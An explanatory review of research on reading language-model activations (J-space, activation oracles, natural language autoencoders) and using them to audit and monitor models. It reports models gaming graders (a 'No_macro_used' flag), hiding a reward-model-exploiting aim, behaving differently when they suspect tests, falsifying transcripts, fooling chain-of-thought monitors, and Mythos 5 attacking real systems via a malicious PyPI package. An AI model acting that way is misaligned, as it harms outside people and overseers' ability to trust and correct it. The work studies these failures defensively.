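The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that specialised systems in the brain share selected information through a common channel with limited capacity. People can report this information and reason with it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see many of the same functions in the J-space, but their first draft questioned two of the similarities.

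The Anthropic researchers thought 25 concepts was a lot, given that people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. They then gave the model long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category was present, including words the model hadn't reached yet. Many of the 25 active directions may therefore represent different words for the same idea.

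The neuroscientists also asked whether information enters the J-space abruptly, as it seems to enter the workspace in the brain. The researchers tested this by blending the embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, the activations settled on one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

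Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they say in the external commentary that the evidence doesn't yet show that these form a single system. Separate mechanisms might make different concepts available, for example one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The J-lens could pick up concepts from all of them, because it selects whatever tends to influence the model's words.

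The researchers did find some shared machinery in the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that copied J-lens directions most strongly and accurately from one position to another. Disabling these heads reduced how often the model named injected concepts from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues consider this the right kind of evidence but find it inconclusive, because each head might carry only some of the concepts. Nobody has yet worked out what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

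### Results without the working

For anyone who wants a model to explain its answers, the most revealing example may be the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped these intermediate results and observed how the answer changed:

- Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
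- Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7.
- Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also led to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

The same number had different effects depending on which step it replaced, so the model was using these results in its calculation and not just preparing to say them. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space, and only its result, 21, appeared there.

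A model that drew on its J-space could therefore report that it had reached 21 and then doubled it, but not how it had added 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this pattern, and Dehaene and Naccache make the same connection.

For the steps that do enter the J-space, the experiments show only that the model could put them into words. The researchers didn't ask the model afterwards how it had answered the question about legs or done the calculation. If they had, it might have worked out the steps again from the prompt instead of recalling them. A true report of a J-space state could also be a poor explanation of what the model wrote. "Spanish" was in the J-space while the model continued the Spanish passage, so the model could truthfully have reported that it had the language in mind, but swapping that state for "French" didn't change what it wrote.

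## Training models to put activations into words

The J-lens lists words without showing how they are related, so researchers have also tried giving activations to a language model that describes them in sentences. Such a model can describe things that no single word covers, but it can also make things up just as fluently.

### Pasting an activation into another prompt

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), requires no training. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model processes a description of the Eiffel Tower. Researchers save the activation at the last token, start a second run with the prompt "The name of the city is", and replace one of that run's activations with the saved one. If the second run continues with "Paris", the saved activation probably encoded the city.

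The result depends on the wording of the prompt and on the layer that receives the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers generally try every layer and count a success if any output contains the answer. A Llama model with 32 layers therefore gets 32 attempts at each question.

### Readers trained to answer questions

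LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues (2024), trains the second model to answer questions about activations. Each training example needs a right answer, so the researchers use texts that supply one. If a chatbot was instructed to talk like a pirate, for instance, they can give the second model activations from the conversation, ask how the chatbot will speak, and check the reply against the instruction.

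*Activation Oracles* (2025) adds yes-or-no questions and practice at predicting the text before or after an activation to this training. Training took about a million examples and, for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, only 10 GPU-hours. The researchers also used the oracles, without retraining them, on fine-tuned versions of each model.

A reader can do well on such questions without learning anything about the target model, whose activations it reads. Activations preserve much of the text, so the reader may recover the text and work out the answer itself. Researchers call this text inversion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the text and the question but no activations. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, it got 64 per cent right, the same as the LatentQA reader. Patchscopes got 38 per cent.

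They then tested whether the answers came from information in the model being read or in the reader. They trained a Llama model on biographies of invented people, then put questions about these people to readers that had no access to the biographies. The table shows how often each method named a person's country correctly.

| Countries in the biographies | Text alone | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
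|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the person's name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled among the people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader succeeded only when the name hinted at the answer. After the shuffle, the readers did better at naming the attributes that the names suggested than the ones the target had learned. When a reader had learned facts about invented people that the target hadn't, it answered many questions about them correctly, although the target's activations couldn't have contained the answers. Some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

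Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle read a model's activations immediately before the model answered A or B. The oracle scored 0.55 at predicting the answer, where guessing scores 0.5. But it beat a language model that had only the text at predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought, so it was getting some information from the activations. To partially remedy invented and vague answers, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions.

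### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The wording of a question can mislead an oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by ten per cent. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

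Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions and no right answers. It pairs two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

1. Researchers save the target's activation h at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescale it to length 1.
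2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description z, made up of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z. A learned linear map with a constant added turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, R(z).

Training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

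and the researchers report progress as

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 0.7 of the variance.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because it outputs whole words and the error can't be backpropagated through the choice of words. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is its negative squared error, −‖h − R(z)‖². If four descriptions have squared errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.2. Training makes the last description more likely because its error is below average, and the first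 less likely because its error is above average. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to its original style.

A verbaliser that starts as an exact copy of the target writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in the place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage an NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

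An NLA's descriptions often mention what the model expects or considers, but the NLA learned this way of writing from summaries in which Claude, having seen only the text, guessed what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that an earlier Claude model chose this rhyme before it started the second line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break suggested that Opus 4.6 did too. The description mentioned rabbits repeatedly, though it also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt.

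To test whether this activation affected the rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this direction to the target's activation at the line break,

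h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". About half the time the steering worked, with endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced oddities like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes the errors they share, so the method can work even though each reconstruction is imperfect. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

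The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but gave it a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than when steered in a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

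*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the altered state influenced the answer but questions whether this shows that the model has a belief about rewards. Adding the direction may be like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. A belief, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to the steering in the same way.

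### Right themes, wrong details

NLAs often produce descriptions containing plainly false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which tests the method independently of the first paper's examples, includes a case where the text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The NLA's description correctly identified a Korean-language event at a university, but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago.

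To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had another model extract every claim it could check against that text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, which were mixed with invented quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, the NLA might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentioned.

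The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and using them as hypotheses to test by other means. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The study covers only claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim about the model's plans, such as "the model is planning to end with a rabbit", by rereading the prompt. Repetition is also weaker evidence for such claims, since the same verbaliser writes every description and could repeat its own mistake.

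### What a good reconstruction proves

In the three-unit code, the pattern for tiger was (1, 0, 1). A reconstructor can rebuild this pattern from the description "a tiger". It can also rebuild it from "the model is afraid of tigers" if it ignores everything except the last word. It could even rebuild it from "a kettle" if training had led both halves of the NLA to use that word for tigers. All three descriptions would get a perfect score.

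*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* bases its main criticism on cases like the second. A description has to identify an activation, but it doesn't have to be right about what the activation does. Suppose an NLA writes both that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be missing or false without lowering the score.

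Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. The critics reply that removing a false but related claim also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, which suggests that the score measures closeness to the right activation. The trends were too noisy to judge single claims, and all the deleted claims were about the text.

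The kettle case is a private code between the two halves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. The scores fell only slightly, so the NLA wasn't relying on exact wording or order. These tests could still miss a code based on meaning, since the French word for "kettle" would work as well as the English one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a more suitable check, scoring the descriptions with a second reconstructor that didn't train with the verbaliser and so doesn't share its conventions.

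Another difficulty is that an activation contains a lot of information about recent words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs that read activations from 12 positions. An NLA could therefore score in the published range by copying a little text, without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. In practice, descriptions do quote the text, but mostly in short fragments. A standard NLA's descriptions shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 11.2 for the version that read 12 positions.

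### Tests with known answers

Because the reconstruction score proves so little, better evidence comes from cases where researchers know what a description should reveal. For example, they train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for twelve such models, each hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLAs trained on the original models, which had no secret word, produced descriptions containing the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

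A reader could sometimes guess the secret word from hints in the text. But in similar models, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned the word most often at the start of the reply, before the model had written a hint. Text inversion can't easily explain that finding. The finding also doesn't contradict the results with invented people, because the verbaliser could already produce the word "moon" and only had to detect that it was active.

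In further tests, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the date of a book excerpt, the age of a blogger, and the native language of an essayist. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The activations apparently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. The verbaliser may also have worked out some of these answers from the text it recovered, since training had given it more practice at describing texts.

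Another test comes closest to examining why a model gave its answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again. They concluded that the square had misled Qwen if it now answered correctly, and that it hadn't if Qwen repeated the mistake. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activation at the square and estimated whether the square had misled Qwen.

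Scores on this test improved early in training, then plateaued despite further training and every improvement Bazzani and Mossing made to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which using NLAs and other tools that read activations was no better than using the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood likewise reports that NLA outputs can mention an influence but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome.

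Longer training even made some descriptions less useful. After the first 100 of 500 training steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period. They also named the method behind an answer to a maths problem less often, which is a serious loss for anyone interested in reasoning. A likely reason for both declines is that the verbaliser has limited space and fills it with whatever most improves reconstruction.

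Some of the problems have partial fixes. Bazzani and Mossing let the verbaliser read 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, they also had Claude reward claims that matched the text and penalise those that didn't, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague, and described the Korean event as being in a "likely university setting". Claude ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so even the successful version didn't directly reward the verbaliser for getting those right.

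### Models trained on explanations of themselves

If researchers already know what a state does, they can train a model on the right explanation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained such explanations with established interpretability methods and trained models to predict three things:

- what kind of text activates a given feature
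- how the output changes when researchers patch in an activation from another prompt
- how the answer changes when they remove a hint from the prompt

They then compared a model trained to explain itself with other models trained on the same explanations. The self-explaining model was a copy trained to explain the original, which stayed fixed.

In the second and third tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were both trained to explain Qwen's behaviour. Qwen predicted the exact result of patching in 64 per cent of cases and Llama in 54 per cent. For the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83 and 58 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored only 5 per cent on patching and 9 per cent on hints, where it nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change nothing. Qwen therefore needed training to explain these effects, but it learned to explain its own behaviour better than Llama learned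 to explain it.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether training also improves a model's reports about its decisions. After GPT-4o learned to choose as invented characters would, the weights it reported giving to different factors correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, the correlation was 0.10.

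The researchers then trained the model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.50 to 0.75. Training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, which makes it less likely that they had only learned a trick for the invented characters.

These reports are accurate, but they don't show that the models have privileged access to information nobody could recover from their behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues worked out the true weights by applying a standard statistical method to the models' choices. Any outsider with enough examples could do the same, probably more accurately than the model, so the reports are useful mainly because asking the model is quicker.

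### Self-knowledge or a shared format?

A model may explain its own activations well simply because it already uses their format. The same direction can represent "city names" in one Llama model and nothing in particular in a Qwen model. If that is its only advantage, a different model with a similar format should explain those activations just as well.

In the first task of Li, Guo and colleagues, explainers described either a feature's direction or a complete activation from Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the descriptions of features by comparing them with existing labels. The score for complete activations measures how well a description predicted where similar activations would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

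| Explainer | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B, a model closely related to the target, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the target's activations to its own format. It did far better when the researchers first trained a linear map aligning the two models' activations. Both results support the objection. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that similar activations predict good explanations, although they still describe the advantage as privileged access.

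Format may not explain the whole gap. Even with the pre-trained map, the larger model stayed well behind on complete activations, though a linear map may not be able to fully convert one format into another. The result on the hint task is harder to explain by format, because the explainer reads the question and the hint as text, with no inserted activations. Qwen still beat Llama on that task by 25 percentage points.

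That gap could also arise because Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. This is the advantage that Binder and colleagues found, and it doesn't require Qwen to inspect any of the steps that lead to its answer. A fairer test would compare Qwen with a closely related model, as in the table, and give both models the original model's answers without the hints.

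### Is the translator part of the model?

Whether an NLA lets a model recover its own reasoning depends partly on whether the verbaliser counts as the same model as the target. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, but training changes its weights and, as with the model trained to detect steering, may create an ability that the target lacks. The verbaliser also runs separately, on an activation taken from the target, and the target never receives the description.

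The separation is useful because someone who asks a model about its reasoning has to trust it to answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might describe a state truthfully even if the target would lie about it, because the verbaliser's reward depends on conveying the whole activation. For this purpose, a translator is more useful as an outside instrument that shares the target's format than as the target's own account of itself. Anthropic uses NLAs this way to audit models before release.

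But an NLA describes only states, usually from one layer, and not the operations that connect them. Its description at the line break could mention a rabbit without showing how the model found the rhyme. The models that Li, Guo and colleagues trained on patching experiments come closer to describing the operations, since they predict what changing a state would do. They learn from experiments that researchers have already run, so any mistake in how those experiments represent the network would carry over into the explanations.

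The target model could also be given an NLA's description of its activations while it works. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of its own values and act on it, and the model would then have something similar. But it would be reading the same text as its users, and would need another source of information to tell which parts the verbaliser had made up.

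## Audits and monitoring of models in use

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what a description of its activations should reveal, but auditors of a new model don't know what they are looking for, so they have to check whatever they find by other means. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors investigated unexplained behaviour using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into short descriptions.

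### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

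Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. NLAs often invent details, but naming languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

The researchers suspected a mistake in the training data. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They later found training examples like this, so the NLA had led them to a mistake they could confirm without relying on the NLA. Proving that these examples caused the problem would require retraining the model without them.

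### An answer that ignored the tool

The auditors also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which is a quite different method, supported this account of part of the model's reasoning. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool, and the final answer drew on both results but more strongly on the earlier one.

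The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This interpretation is reasonable, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview also included a case where the motive was the difficulty. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, though the model never wrote that it was. Anyone reading the script could see the macro, but the motive came from the NLA's description and is much harder to confirm.

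### Suspicions of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. To look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't say so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had a language model judge whether the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 per cent of them.

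One positive description out of 50 was enough to flag a response, so a false-positive rate of only 0.1 per cent per description would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. The researchers therefore needed a comparison with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations at Anthropic, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on ten of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in conversations from users who had agreed to share them for training.

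Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the suspicion. They steered the model with a direction found by comparing prompts with and without an announcement of a test. On all six sets of tests, adding the direction raised the share of flagged responses, and subtracting it lowered the share. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 sets to look more like real requests. For example, one chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in every set, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

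Each check has a weakness. Benchmark questions have a distinctive style, so the verbaliser might identify them from text it recovers from the activations. In the steering test, it might just report the direction that the researchers added. Together, the checks make it likely that the NLA detects information about being in a test, but they can't establish that the model had formed a belief about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

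Asking the model would be easier, but the question might prompt it to consider evidence it had ignored, and its answer might be dishonest.

### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds only if they know what the model is hiding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It added chocolate to recipes, for example, because the study claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

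An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used whatever other tools it had, and wrote a report. Noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The value of an NLA depended on which training data the agent could search:

- Without any training data, agents with an NLA could identify the cause, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed.
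- With all the training data, agents succeeded more often if they also had an NLA.
- With only the text from the first stage of training, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

In the last case, agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search everything, because those agents mostly looked through data from the later stages. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of the three cases. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

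The success without training data is impressive, but the researchers had some advantages. They knew from earlier work which layer to examine, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know. The choice mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which favours tools that read activations. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found.

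The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents. It may have drawn partly on that knowledge rather than on the activations. If so, the result is weaker evidence about what the model was thinking, though this doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret.

### What did Mythos 5 believe about its targets?

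Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Investigators had to work out what the models had been thinking. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

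Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted these statements as sincere. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had been wrong to do so. Its researchers had shown the evidence from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without context. These copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only three points, about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often, but its actions didn't change significantly until it received a message stating outright that it was on the public internet.

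These experiments showed that the stated reasoning was biased, but not whether the model privately doubted that reasoning, so the researchers read its activations in two ways. The first method, the template lens, scores activations by their similarity to those that usually precede a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. The second method, an NLA, produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real for 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions for which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt.

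Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt, which seems right. Copies of Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence as real, and a verbaliser that started as a copy of the model might do the same with the text it recovered. In that case, the description would reflect the verbaliser's judgement of the evidence rather than the model's.

The researchers also used NLAs on the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the attack. A phrase like "building a justification for continuing" might therefore just describe the text the model was writing.

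A second case, involving an unreleased research model, had a better control. The researchers asked this model whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers but continued anyway in 210 of those, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But ten in 210 is only about 5 per cent. If the comparison consisted of only the other 15 of the 225 answers, then at that rate we would expect to find no sign in about half of such comparisons by chance.

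Anthropic says it still puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Activation readings contributed to the investigation, but its main conclusions rest on what the models wrote and did.

Other investigators reached similar conclusions by studying behaviour. In a separate exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it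 said an attack would harm real people.

Other investigators have had no access to activations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Neither OpenAI's report nor the investigators' contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators also couldn't ask the main model involved new questions, because it was no longer available.

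### What an audit can miss

The Russian replies show that activation descriptions can help auditors find a real fault. But we can't estimate from such successes what share of faults the auditors found, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Researchers could count failures in the audit with a known answer, but in a real audit, a model with no hidden fault may look the same as one whose fault the tools missed.

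Audits have a few known misses. In one test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA flagged fewer of these responses than simply reading the text did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. More seriously, Anthropic's auditing before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the attack through PyPI. The tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no legitimate solution.

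Neel Nanda has drawn the same distinction between finding a problem and ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a passage in which Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

Monitoring a model in use is harder than auditing it, because the monitor has to judge far more conversations. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million harmless conversations, people would have 10,000 false alarms to review. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits aren't well understood.

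Monitors that read the chain of thought can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might have detected signs of doubt, but its users would need to know how often the same signs appear when nothing is wrong.

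### Why two teams changed their aims

For years, the most ambitious goal of interpretability was to explain how all the pieces of a network produce its behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from that goal over the previous year. It said it would work on problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by measurable results on specific tasks.

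The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to improve the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that classifiers built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was largely false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they remained useful for discovering things that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

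Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Such steering can have side effects, so this rate may not match the rate in ordinary use, but it showed that the original result was misleading. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probes and the written chain of thought, and to develop something more complicated only if these fail.

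Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while describing activations in words has gone better. Lindsey also cites more urgent needs, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed, and incidents like the attack through PyPI have created a demand for investigations of why models act as they do.

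### The case for a complete account

Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. But the DeepMind team says ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, and it doesn't argue that everyone should stop.

One reason to keep trying to describe mechanisms in detail is that this work produces ways to check the results of simpler methods. It led to attribution graphs, and in the case of the ignored tool, the NLA's account became much more credible when an attribution graph agreed with it. If researchers had developed only methods that were immediately useful, they would have had fewer independent ways to discover that an NLA's account was fabricated.

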